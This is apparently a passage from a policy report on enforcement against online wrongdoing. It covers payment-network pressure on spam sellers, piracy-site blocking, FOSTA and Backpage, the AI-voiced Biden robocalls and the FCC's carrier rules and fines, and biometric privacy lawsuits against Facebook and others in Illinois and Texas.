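McCoy and colleagues tracked the effects of complaints by placing orders with 40 of these selling organizations over two years. An account named in a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The researchers compared 48 such accounts with 185 that had dropped out of use without a known complaint. After a complaint, the next order went through the same bank 11% of the time, compared with 36% for the other accounts. In 69% of cases after a complaint, the seller had moved to a different bank. In 21%, the researchers could no longer buy anything, hardly more than the 18% for accounts without complaints. Complaints therefore cost sellers money and took up their time but seldom shut them down.

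Pirated software was the exception. One large software company pursued every organization that sold its programs and complained again whenever one of them opened a new account. In 6 of the 16 cases where a software account received complaints, no later order succeeded. In late November 2011 one organization told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and about a week later a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the others had closed too. A Latvian bank that had served several of them failed at about the same time, so complaints may not explain all of the disruption. McCoy and colleagues concluded that occasional account closures raise sellers' costs, but driving sellers out of business takes relentless follow-up.

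The surviving sellers adapted. Two software sellers dropped the complaining company's products and kept the rest, since only a brand's owner could complain about that brand. Pharmacies disguised their payments as purchases of groceries or cosmetics, and the share of their transactions with a false category rose from about 10% in 2010 to about 70% by mid-2012. Others tried to keep out test buyers by asking for identity documents, which also drove away customers. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. McCoy (2016) said in a talk that payment processors working for counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

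The banks closed these accounts because of their contracts with Visa and its rivals, not because a court or statute required it. A test purchase cost only a few tens of dollars, but the victims who used the system were large companies that could pay investigators to keep buying.

### Blocking one pirate site or many

An internet provider can refuse to connect its customers to a foreign website's address, though it cannot close the site. The UK High Court first ordered providers to block a piracy site this way in October 2011. Later orders covered the six largest providers, which together had 98% of the market.

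Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, compared three rounds of blocking orders. The first, in 2012, blocked only The Pirate Bay, the country's most popular piracy site. The second blocked 19 video piracy sites in November 2013, and the third blocked 53 more a year later. Each order affected almost everyone in the country at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. If the blocks changed behaviour, heavy users should have changed the most. The researchers had the browsing records of 24,620 people for 2014, but only averages for ten groups of users for the earlier rounds.

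After each blocking order, visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80% to 95%. After the Pirate Bay order, its users went to other piracy sites or used virtual private networks, which hide the country a person is connecting from, and their use of legal services did not lastingly increase. But affected users made about 8% more visits to paid streaming sites after the 2013 order than they otherwise would have, and 7% to 12% more after the 2014 order.

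The most likely reason is the effort of finding another site. Someone who loses one piracy site probably knows a second, but someone who loses several has to find new ones, learn to use them and risk downloading malicious software. A general fear of the law is a weaker explanation because it should have reduced every kind of piracy. In 2013, visits fell only to sites that stored files, and many of the blocked sites had linked to those files. Visits to unblocked torrent sites, where users copy files from one another, did not fall.

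The 2014 blocks brought legal services a modest gain of about one extra streaming visit per affected person every four to six months, though Danaher and colleagues estimate that they also brought in 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers a month. Danaher and colleagues could follow people for only three months after each order. They give no figure for the overall fall in piracy because heavy users had already begun to visit other piracy sites less before the 2014 blocks. *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier summary by Smith, put the fall at 22% among affected users.

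The researchers belong to a centre that receives unrestricted gifts from the American film industry's trade association. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher says the centre guarantees his right to publish his results regardless of what the studios think of them. The finding the studios would have liked least, that blocking a single site achieves little, also matches an earlier Dutch study of The Pirate Bay.

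Closing a site that stores pirated files can achieve more than blocking. When US authorities shut down Megaupload, which held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, two studios' digital film revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5%, according to a study that Danaher and colleagues cite. When authorities closed Kino.to, a German-language site that only collected links, new link sites replaced it. A pirate can rebuild a list of links far more cheaply than a store of films.

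### Backpage and the law of 2018

Craigslist was the largest online market for commercial sex in the United States until 2010, when it closed its adult section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers moved to Backpage, another classified advertising website, which then became the largest. Some of the people advertised on these sites were victims of sex trafficking, which in US law means commercial sex involving a child, or an adult subjected to force, fraud or coercion.

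Victims had little chance of suing such a site. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 statute with which Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The protection does not extend to federal crimes, so federal prosecutors could always bring charges. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which became law in April 2018, created an exception to Section 230. *New GAO Report confirms* (2021), by the campaign group Fight for the Future, objects to this exception. FOSTA also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people or if its operator recklessly disregards that it is contributing to sex trafficking. People injured by these more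 serious offences can sue for damages.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked how often anyone had used these powers. Its report *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that by March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case for the more serious offence, against the owner of a site called CityXGuide, and had not sought restitution for victims. One person had sued for damages under the provision, and a court dismissed the case. In an earlier prosecution for the basic offence, the judge acquitted the defendant of that charge.

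Prosecutors could act against websites without FOSTA. Between 2014 and 2020 they brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled sites in this market, mostly under older racketeering and money laundering laws. Three of the cases concerned Backpage, which federal authorities had seized five days before FOSTA became law. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that three years might be too soon to call FOSTA of little use.

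The seizure and the law came so close together that GAO could not separate their effects. Many remaining sites moved their servers and domain registrations to countries where prostitution is legal, and no single site replaced Backpage. Buyers and sellers turned to social media, to "sugar dating" sites, and to "hobby boards", where buyers review the people they have paid for sex.

Investigations became harder after Backpage was seized. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, and the police were familiar with its records. Operators abroad may ignore such requests, and a formal request through a foreign government can take months or years. The FBI reported in 2019 that its ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had fallen significantly since the seizure. GAO did not measure whether trafficking itself had risen or fallen, so its findings don't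 show whether the disruption outweighed the lost evidence.

Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) recounts critics' warnings that the law would harm sex workers and restrict speech. While Congress was debating it, a reporter for The New Republic repeatedly heard that closing the sites would make people in the trade more vulnerable. GAO found some indirect support for this. Spam and scams increased on the remaining advertising sites, possibly in part because their operators could not afford the screening that Backpage had done.

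The most direct evidence is a survey by Blunt and Wolf (2020), published as *Erased* by Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' collective. Of roughly a hundred people who worked online, more than 70% reported greater financial insecurity after the changes, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The collective opposed the law, and people who had suffered may have been more likely to respond. The survey is therefore good evidence that some people were harmed, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

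### When an intermediary must answer for its users

FOSTA's exception is narrow, and Section 230 still blocks most other claims over what users post. Even without Section 230, a victim has to show that the intermediary broke a legal duty. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that allows victims to sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to such an act. The family argued that the companies had aided the attack by letting the Islamic State recruit and raise money on their services.

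The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had offered the Islamic State the same services as everyone else, and their recommendation systems treated its videos like any other content. Knowing in general that terrorists were among their users did not amount to knowingly helping with this attack. The Court also held that failing to remove users does not normally count as assistance unless another law creates a duty to act. It did not need to decide whether Section 230 applied.

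Copyright claims fall outside Section 230. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that promptly removes material after a copyright owner's notice is safe from damages for hosting it. Internet providers get similar protection if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Record companies sued Cox, a large American internet provider, arguing that it had kept serving customers it knew were pirating music because it wanted their fees. In 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

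An appeals court overturned the damages but let part of the verdict stand, and the Supreme Court reversed that part in March 2026. In *Cox v. Sony* it held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. The copyright owner must prove that the company either encouraged infringement or designed the service for it, and continuing to serve known pirates is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, objected that the ruling leaves internet providers with little reason to act against piracy.

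*Taamneh* concerned terrorism and *Cox* concerned copyright, so neither settles how a state court would rule on an ordinary negligence claim. But both make it harder to hold a general-purpose service liable merely because it knew about misuse. A legislature that wants such a service to block or remove harmful material will usually have to require it by statute. Congress has done so for intimate images, which websites must remove within 48 hours of a valid request.

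### Mistaken and abusive notices

The copyright system offers the longest record of what happens when anyone can demand a removal. A website risks a lawsuit if it ignores a valid notice, but usually loses only a page of someone else's work if it obeys a bad one. The person who posted the work can send a counter-notice, and the site can restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The law penalizes a false notice only if the sender knew it was false.

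*Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (Urban and Quilter, 2006) studied several hundred early notices, most of them sent to Google. More than half of the demands to remove links from Google's search results came from businesses apparently targeting a competitor. A decade later, software was sending most notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million requests made over six months, nearly all to Google's search engine. In about 4% of cases, the page did not contain the work the sender said it did. Another 28% raised other doubts, for example because the notice did not identify the material clearly or the use might have been lawful.

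An error rate of 4% implies about 4.5 million demands over the six months that were aimed at the wrong material. The other 28% are harder to interpret, since a doubtful notice can still be correct. Counter-notices did little to correct the errors, because the companies the researchers interviewed rarely received any. Many people never learn that a search engine has removed a link to their page, and others are afraid of being sued.

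### Payment pressure on AI services

Suppose an offshore website sells AI-generated bank statements for $30, paid by card, to people applying for loans they could not otherwise get. For little more than $30, an investigator could buy one and identify the bank that handles the site's card payments. If that bank closed the site's account, the site would need days or weeks to replace it. This is close to the case of the spam shops, and the same pressure should work, at least until the site learns to recognize test buyers or persuades its customers to pay in cryptocurrency.

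The scammer who cloned the grandson's voice, by contrast, sells nothing to the public, so there is no shop to test, and he can ask his victims for cryptocurrency or gift cards. If he uses a downloaded model, cutting off the website that supplied it will not remove it from his computer. Other sites can copy the model's files as easily as pirates copied Kino.to's links. Phone carriers, which already have duties to block illegal calls, are harder for him to avoid.

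Someone also has to detect the wrongdoing. Brand owners paid for the test purchases, and copyright owners gave the British courts lists of sites, so neither the banks nor the internet providers had to search for it. Defrauded pensioners cannot do the same, so for most AI fraud a regulator would have to make the purchases and complaints, or pay someone to make them.

The bank's right to contest a complaint is also weak protection for an honest business. Suppose a lawful voice-cloning service for people losing their speech to illness earns its bank $2,000 a year in fees. A competitor complains that the service is a tool for fraud. The bank is 90% sure the complaint is wrong, but it would face a $25,000 fine if it contested the complaint and lost. Its expected fine of $2,500 is more than a year's fees, so it closes the account. The service needs its own right to see the complaint and get a quick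 independent review, and a competitor who complains carelessly should have to pay for the lost business.

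## Robocalls and the fake Biden call

Banks drop suspect merchants because of pressure from their contracts with Visa, but American phone carriers have legal duties to keep illegal calls off their networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the carriers and can fine those that fail in these duties. It can also fine the callers, and the people they call can sue. Much of this enforcement concerns robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice, usually to numbers that a machine dials. In January 2024, a batch of robocalls using an AI-generated voice led to fines, a criminal trial and a private lawsuit.

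### The calls to New Hampshire voters

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state received 9,581 calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice told them to "save your vote for the November election", as though voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. Biden was not on the ballot, but supporters were asking voters to write in his name. Fortune (2024) reported that the calls displayed the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run the write-in campaign and had nothing to do with the calls.

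The political consultant Steve Kramer was behind the calls. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he admitted drafting the script, hiring an acquaintance to copy Biden's voice, choosing Sullivan's number and arranging for a company to send the calls. The acquaintance, a magician in New Orleans, charged him $150. According to an FCC press release (2024), Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which used Life Corporation, and Life Corporation sent the calls through the phone carrier Lingo Telecom.

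Investigators quickly traced the calls back along that path. The FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024) shows that the phone industry's call-tracing group had reported on the calls by January 31, and that Lingo identified Life Corporation as its customer. Kramer was neither anonymous nor abroad, unlike the scammer who called the pensioner in Ohio, so if penalties on callers work, they should have worked on him.

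### Kramer's fine, trial and default judgment

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID. The agency's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned others like him that "we will find you and you will pay", as quoted in NEPM's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024). Kramer did not pay, and the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) records that the agency referred the debt to the Justice Department in December.

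Kramer runs little immediate risk by refusing to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that an FCC fine binds nobody until the Justice Department sues and wins. The FCC cannot seize the money, an unpaid fine earns no interest, and the agency may not hold it against the person in its other proceedings. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that such fines don't violate the right to a jury trial because they create no duty to pay. To collect from Kramer, the Justice Department would have to sue by September 2029 and prove the whole case again, before a jury if he wanted one.

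New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on 22 counts of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, which could have brought decades in prison. He testified in June 2025 that he had wanted to warn people about AI in politics and had considered the calls his "one good deed this year". He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, held against the wishes of the national Democratic Party. The jury acquitted him on every count without giving reasons, so it isn't clear whether the jurors accepted that argument.

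Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had meanwhile sued Kramer and the companies in the chain under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and state law. Because Kramer never appeared in court, the judge entered a default judgment against him in November 2025. It ordered him to pay each of the three voters $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing again anywhere in the country. Kramer told Insurance Journal that he had ignored the case because a jury had already acquitted him, and that he would not pay. An acquittal is no defence to a civil claim, which requires less proof. Unlike the FCC's fine, this judgment is binding, but the voters may have to go back to court to find and seize his assets.

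The state, a federal agency and private citizens each correctly identified Kramer and took action against him, but by late November 2025 he was refusing to pay anyone. Whether he could pay is unknown. In the deterrence formula, the chance of being held to account has to include the chance that somebody collects, which has so far been low for Kramer. He also said he was not acting for money, and a person with a political motive may not weigh a fine as the formula assumes.

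### What the FCC won from Lingo

Lingo did less wrong than Kramer but came out of the case with more obligations. American carriers digitally sign the calls they put on the network. The highest level of signature, A, means the carrier knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the displayed number. Lingo put an A-level signature on 3,978 of the calls, though the displayed number belonged to Sullivan.

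Lingo had relied on Life Corporation, a customer of 16 years, which had certified that it checked its own clients' numbers. Lingo did not otherwise check whether the caller had a right to use this number. After the FCC proposed a $2 million penalty in May 2024, Lingo said that it had complied with every rule. In August it agreed to pay $1 million and accept conditions. According to National Law Review, the main conditions are that Lingo must use independent records to verify each customer's identity and line of business, and may give the top signature only to calls from numbers that it issued itself. Each breach allows the FCC to extend the agreement by 12 months.

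The second condition would have prevented the false signature, since Lingo had not issued Sullivan's number, but the calls could still have gone out with a lower-level signature. The conditions also bind only one carrier.

The FCC had a stronger threat against Lingo than a fine. On February 6, 2024, it had warned the company that it could order the next carriers in the chain to stop accepting Lingo's calls. Losing those connections would have ended Lingo's business, which probably explains the settlement better than the $2 million does. The FCC cannot use this threat against a consultant who hires other companies to send his messages, because he has no connection of his own to lose.

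The private lawsuit also got further with the companies than with Kramer. The judge denied an early injunction, finding that the voters did not face irreparable harm and that their request was too vague. But the League of Women Voters reports that Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation later accepted a court-approved plan to prevent misleading robocalls. The parties agreed to drop Lingo from the suit after it settled with the FCC, so the court never decided whether a carrier in its position is liable to the people called.

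None of these cases named the maker of the voice-cloning software as a defendant. A commercial tool that blocked attempts to copy a sitting president's voice might have prevented the recording at almost no cost, though the magician could still have used a model that runs on a home computer.

### Fines that go unpaid

Kramer's refusal is typical. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal obtained federal records showing that the FCC had ordered illegal callers to pay $208.4 million since 2015 and that the government had collected $6,790, or about three cents for every $1,000. According to the version of the article published by Fox News, the FCC said that it has no power to enforce its own fines and that many of the callers are individuals or small operations that sometimes can't pay in full.

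The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that pursues illegal telemarketers, had done better. By 2019 it had collected $121 million of $1.5 billion, about 8%, though its total also included money it had sought for fraud victims. By the end of fiscal year 2025 it had brought 173 lawsuits over unwanted calls and collected nearly $400 million, according to the FTC. The agency takes its cases to court, and it has sued companies that sell calling software and internet phone service, which may have more money to lose than the scammers they serve.

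Two official accounts of robocall fines in 2024 appear to conflict. The FCC told Congress that neither it nor the Justice Department had collected any that year under the main robocall provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) states that the Justice Department "recovered" a $9.9 million penalty from an Idaho resident in 2024.

The likely explanation is that a court ordered the payment but the money did not arrive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man* announces a judgment against Scott Rhodes, who made thousands of abusive calls with faked numbers in 2018, but does not mention payment. The process was also slow, even though the government won. The FCC fined Rhodes in January 2021, the Justice Department sued him that September, and the court ruled in March 2024, more than five years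 after the calls.

Most cases do not get that far. The Justice Department actively pursued two of the nine cases that the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023. The Congressional Research Service explains that the department often cannot find the people responsible or has more urgent cases. In 2024, the department settled another case with a $10 million penalty against a company that had helped send billions of illegal calls, but the government suspended payment because the company could not pay.

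In 2023 Rosenworcel asked Congress to let the FCC go to court to collect its own fines. An earlier bill would have allowed this when the Justice Department failed to act within a set time. Such a power would help in cases like Kramer's, where the government knows who owes the money and may have other priorities. But it would do little to collect fines from callers nobody can find, and nothing to collect them from a company with no money.

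### The car-warranty calls

In August 2023 the FCC imposed its largest fine, $299,997,000, on a group of companies that had made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021, offering worthless extensions to car warranties. The companies had used more than a million different caller ID numbers to reach over 500 million phones (FCC, 2023). Two of the central figures, Roy Cox and Aaron Jones, were already under court-ordered lifetime bans on telemarketing. The bans had not stopped them, and the fine was unlikely to do so either. The companies did not respond when the FCC proposed the fine, and in September the agency referred the unpaid amount to the Justice Department.

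By then the calls had largely ended. In 2022 the FCC had first allowed carriers to cut off the group's traffic and then ordered them to. According to *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2023), the number of car-warranty calls then fell by 99%. Measured against the 2021 rate of about 1.7 billion calls a month, that would have left about 17 million a month.

The blocking order probably caused most of the drop in calls, since it cut off the companies' access to the network a year before the fine, although Ohio's attorney general also sued members of the group at about the same time. The 99% figure is the regulator's own and covers only one type of sales pitch, so a caller who switched from selling warranties to impersonating a bank would still count toward the drop.

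The Congressional Research Service notes that robocalls often fall after regulators stop a major scam, then rebound as callers find new numbers or methods. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 per person. That total includes lawful calls such as school closures and prescription reminders, but scam and telemarketing calls rose by 15.6% in 2025, according to figures cited in *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026).

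The trend in complaints is more favourable. The FTC reports that robocall complaints peaked in fiscal year 2017, declined steadily until 2024 and rose again in 2025, though they remained well below the peak. People may be getting fewer of the worst calls, or they may have stopped answering and reporting them. Scammers could also switch to automated text messages, which carriers do not have to sign. These messages rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023.

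### What carriers must do

Carriers had few duties of this kind until Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019. Their duties now begin when a customer signs up for service and extend to the handling of calls.

The originating carrier, which puts the call on the network, must first take steps to verify who is buying the service and whether they are likely to use it lawfully, but the FCC has not prescribed those steps. Lingo's reliance on a customer's own certificate shows the risk of letting carriers choose the steps themselves. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on what information carriers should collect and how they should check it.

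The originating carrier then signs the call using a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which large carriers have had to use on their internet-based networks since June 2021. Level A means that the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. Level B means that the carrier knows the customer but has not confirmed that right. Level C means only that the call entered the network through this carrier, which has no relationship with the person who made it. The recipient's phone company uses the signature to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

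A carrier must also check the company handing it calls. Every carrier must register with the FCC and file its plan for preventing illegal robocalls, and other carriers must refuse calls that come directly from a company that isn't registered. Removal from the register therefore works like the threat against Lingo. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 carriers that had turned up in traces of suspicious calls, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others.

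If an illegal call gets through, the industry's tracing group asks the recipient's phone company which company passed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the originating carrier or a dead end. Since January 2024, each company has had to answer within 24 hours. Before the group existed, investigators needed a separate subpoena for each company in the chain. In 2024, 69% of completed traces ended with the originating carrier warning or cutting off the caller, down from 84% in 2023.

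The FCC can then notify a carrier that it is carrying suspected illegal traffic. If the carrier does not respond adequately or lets similar calls continue, the agency issues an initial order giving it a last chance to comply. Starting 30 days after a final order, every carrier directly connected to the noncompliant one must refuse all its calls. Unlike a fine, this cutoff does not require the Justice Department to win a trial.

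The weak point is that a new carrier can easily replace an old one. An internet phone company can run on rented servers, with a virtual office, online sign-ups and very few staff. Wholesale calls to American mobiles cost less than a cent a minute, and billing in six-second units makes it cheap to dial thousands of people who hang up. The tracing group found 270 carriers in 2023 and 275 in 2024 that had not appeared in its earlier traces.

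### Calls from abroad

Call signing works least well on the calls that are hardest to police by other means. When a call arrives from another country, the first American carrier to handle it, known as the gateway provider, usually doesn't know who made it, so it can honestly give the call only a C. A call from a daughter in Lisbon and a call from a scammer showing a bank's number can both have that rating, so the recipient's phone company learns little from it.

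Signatures can also be lost in transit, because internet-based networks carry them but older phone circuits don't. Altwlkany and colleagues cite research showing that robocallers have adapted to both gaps, and conclude that the system has not been effective. The Congressional Research Service is more positive, reporting that call signing was credited with an 11% fall in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022. But by early 2026 only about 45% of calls were fully signed. Even a correct signature doesn't verify what the caller will say, and a scammer who legitimately rents a number can qualify for an A.

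The FCC has therefore put more responsibility on gateway providers. Since April 2023, these American carriers have had to refuse calls showing American numbers if the foreign company passing them on is missing from the register. To comply, a carrier only has to look up the company's name, without identifying the caller or listening to the call.

In April 2026 the FCC proposed a $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam, a gateway provider that had apparently failed to do this. According to Roth Jackson's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* (2026), Voxbeam accepted 60,873 calls over three days in 2025 from Axfone, a foreign company that had never been on the register. Many of the calls displayed the customer-service or fraud-prevention numbers of large American banks. Axfone's account had made no calls since November 2018, so the sudden surge should have looked odd.

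The FCC verified 2,250 of the calls and proposed a fine of $2,500 for each, or $5.625 million. It reduced this by 20%, to $4.5 million, because Voxbeam had blocked Axfone within 24 hours of the first tracing request. If each of the 60,873 calls had lasted a minute and earned Voxbeam a cent, its revenue would have been about $600. The proposed fine is more than 7,000 times that, so even a very small chance of having to pay it should persuade a solvent carrier to check the register.

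Voxbeam can still contest the proposal, and the Supreme Court's decision two months later gave all carriers more reason to refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service expects some to do so. A carrier with a reputation to protect may prefer to pay. The FCC is not allowed to punish a carrier for leaving a fine unpaid, but it can still block one that keeps carrying illegal calls.

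### Who gets sued over robocalls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 lets people who receive illegal calls sue. They can recover $500 for each call made with an artificial voice without their consent, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. A separate provision covers sales calls to people on the national Do Not Call list, but only if the same business calls more than once within 12 months.

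The FCC's yearly report to Congress counts complaints, fines and referrals but not private lawsuits, so it does not show how often people use their right to sue. That right is much easier to use against some defendants than others. A pharmacy chain or debt collector that calls without consent gives its name and has an address and a bank account. The car-warranty callers hid behind more than a million numbers, which made it hard even to show that two calls came from the same business.

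There is good evidence that the threat of lawsuits affects lawful businesses. Before calling, companies pay to search an FCC database of reassigned phone numbers. They do so because the search protects them from a lawsuit if the database wrongly shows that a number still belongs to the customer who gave consent. Scammers have no reason to pay for that protection. Private suits therefore probably reduce unwanted calls from real companies but do little about fraud.

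The New Hampshire suit led to a judgment against a dishonest caller, but only after public investigators had begun tracing the calls. Two law firms and an advocacy group represented the plaintiffs, who after 20 months had won $22,500 in damages that Kramer refused to pay. Few people who receive a single scam call could find that much legal help, and few lawyers would take the case for a share of the damages.

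The pensioner in Ohio would also have to show that the call was legally a robocall. The Congressional Research Service takes the view that a targeted call to a relative in a cloned voice is not one unless the scammer also used an automatic dialer. The FCC describes the Act as banning calls with an artificial voice as well as automatically dialed ones, so a court might disagree, but she would first have to find the scammer.

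### A bond for carriers

Some members of Congress want small carriers to post a bond before they can connect calls. A similar requirement in Texas drove some small oil drillers with poor records out of business. The U.S. Senate's *Foreign Robocall Elimination Act* (2025), as a committee sent it to the full Senate in June 2026, would direct the FCC to require a bond of up to $100,000 from carriers joining the register if the FCC finds this necessary to protect the register's integrity. The requirement would apply to carriers that cannot show they have a legitimate business, adequate regulatory supervision, or the means to pay fines. Established companies could qualify for an exemption.

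A bond of that size would hardly help to pay large fines, since it would cover about 2% of the amount proposed against Voxbeam. It could do more to stop people from replacing one banned carrier with another. Suppose the owners of a banned company can set up a new one for $1,000 and expect to earn $40,000 from scam calls before the FCC removes it. Without a bond, they make $39,000 and can do it again. If they must deposit $100,000 and expect to forfeit it, they lose $61,000.

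Most carriers would probably buy the bond from an insurer, which would want to know their record. The Senate bill would allow the FCC to publish a list of carriers that transmit large numbers of illegal robocalls, but a new company would not be on it, so the insurer would need to find out who owned the company and whether the owners had run a banned carrier before.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the cost of a bond could burden honest small carriers and take money from the network upgrades they need for call signing. A bond requirement would probably not have stopped the New Hampshire calls, since a long-established carrier like Lingo might well have been exempt.

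## Face recognition: lawsuits in Illinois, state enforcement in Texas, fines from Europe

Anyone who gets an illegal robocall can sue, but the caller is usually hard to find. Companies that collect faces and fingerprints are easier to find, since most of them are employers, shops and well-known apps. Illinois and Texas both forbid companies to collect this biometric data (measurements of the body that can identify a person) without consent. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that illegally collect their data, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Facebook ran the same face recognition feature in both states, which allows a comparison of how the two systems dealt with the same conduct.

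European privacy regulators had a harder target in Clearview AI, a New York company that collected billions of face photographs from the internet. Clearview appears to have no office or assets in the European Union, so a regulator in Athens or Paris has as much trouble enforcing a decision against it as an American court has against a foreign scammer.

### The right to sue in Illinois

A company in Illinois must get written consent before it scans someone's face or fingerprint, and it may not sell the data. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (*740 ILCS 14/20*), a person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are greater. A winning plaintiff also recovers lawyers' fees and can ask for a court order to stop the violation.

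The fixed sums matter because most people whose faces a company has scanned have lost no money. Without a set award, few of them would sue and few lawyers would help. The award makes it worthwhile for a lawyer to bring a class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone the company treated in the same way. At $1,000 each, a class of 50,000 customers could win $50 million.

The Illinois Supreme Court then made these cases easier to bring. Locke Lord (2023), a law firm, explains that a 2019 ruling against the theme park company Six Flags let plaintiffs sue without proving an actual injury, and that a February 2023 ruling against a trucking company gave them five years to do so. Defendants in other leading cases include a hamburger chain, a railway and Amazon, so the suits have spread well beyond the technology companies that collect the most face data.

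Facebook agreed to the largest settlement, $650 million, in 2020 over its use of face recognition to suggest whom to name in a photograph. The judge who approved the deal in 2021 expected each claimant to receive at least $345, and he awarded the lawyers $97.5 million, or 15% of the settlement. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, lists settlements of $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap.

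Facebook shut down the feature in 2021 and announced that it had deleted the face data of more than a billion people, according to The Federalist (2024). The lawsuit was probably one reason, but almost certainly not the only one. Facebook could have removed the legal risk by switching the feature off in Illinois alone, and it had already stopped turning it on automatically two years earlier.

### When every scan counts

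Two weeks after the ruling on time limits, the Illinois Supreme Court decided a case against White Castle, a hamburger chain that scanned its employees' fingerprints. The court held, by four votes to three, that a company breaks the law again each time it scans or transmits the same person's data without consent. White Castle had estimated that this reading could cost it up to $17 billion. Jaworski and Herman explain in *Each Scan an Accrual* that the majority thought the wording of the statute required it.

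If a small firm's 40 employees clock in and out by fingerprint, each makes 2,500 scans over five years of 250 working days. If the firm never got written consent, it would owe each employee at least $2.5 million, more than many people earn in a lifetime, even if the employee had lost nothing. In total, the firm would owe at least $100 million.

Judges could award less, because the White Castle ruling left the size of an award to the trial court's discretion, according to the law blog Inside Class Actions. But a firm deciding whether to settle could not count on a lenient judge, so the ruling put pressure on it to pay even when it had a reasonable defence. Increasing an award beyond what the firm owns also adds no deterrence.

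In 2024 the Illinois legislature limited each person to one recovery, no matter how many scans the company made. That cuts the small firm's minimum exposure from $100 million to $40,000. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit, a federal court, ruled in April 2026 that the limit also applies to cases already pending when the amendment passed. State courts are free to disagree.

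Large cases have continued since the amendment. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class Comprised Of Customers* (2025) describes a class of more than 100,000 people who used Amazon's "virtual try-on" tool, which processes an image of the customer's face. If they all won, Amazon would owe at least $100 million, or $500 million if the violation was intentional. Potential damages now grow with the number of people affected, which is a better measure of the harm than the number of scans.

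People who warn that private rights of action lead to too many lawsuits usually cite Illinois, and the dispute has returned with AI bills. The warning has some basis, since employers there faced ruinous claims over fingerprint time clocks that had injured nobody. But law firms that defend companies write much of the commentary, and the size of an award does not show how many of the suits were unjustified. The worst excess came from how the law counted violations, and the legislature corrected that without taking away the right to sue.

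### The Texas attorney general's late start

JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) dates the Texas law to 2001, while the law firm Hunton dates it to 2009. Either way, Texas brought no cases under it for more than a decade, until Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in February 2022.

In July 2024 Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion, which the state's attorney general called the largest settlement any single state had ever obtained. The two Facebook settlements are similar in size per resident, at about $45 in Texas and $51 in Illinois. Illinois users who filed claims received payments, while in Texas Meta is paying the state over five years. When the settlement was announced, the attorney general's office did not tell The Texas Tribune (2024) whether the money would go into the state's general fund.

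Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about its collection of face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing. Because the settlement covered all these claims together, it is impossible to say how much was for the face and voice data.

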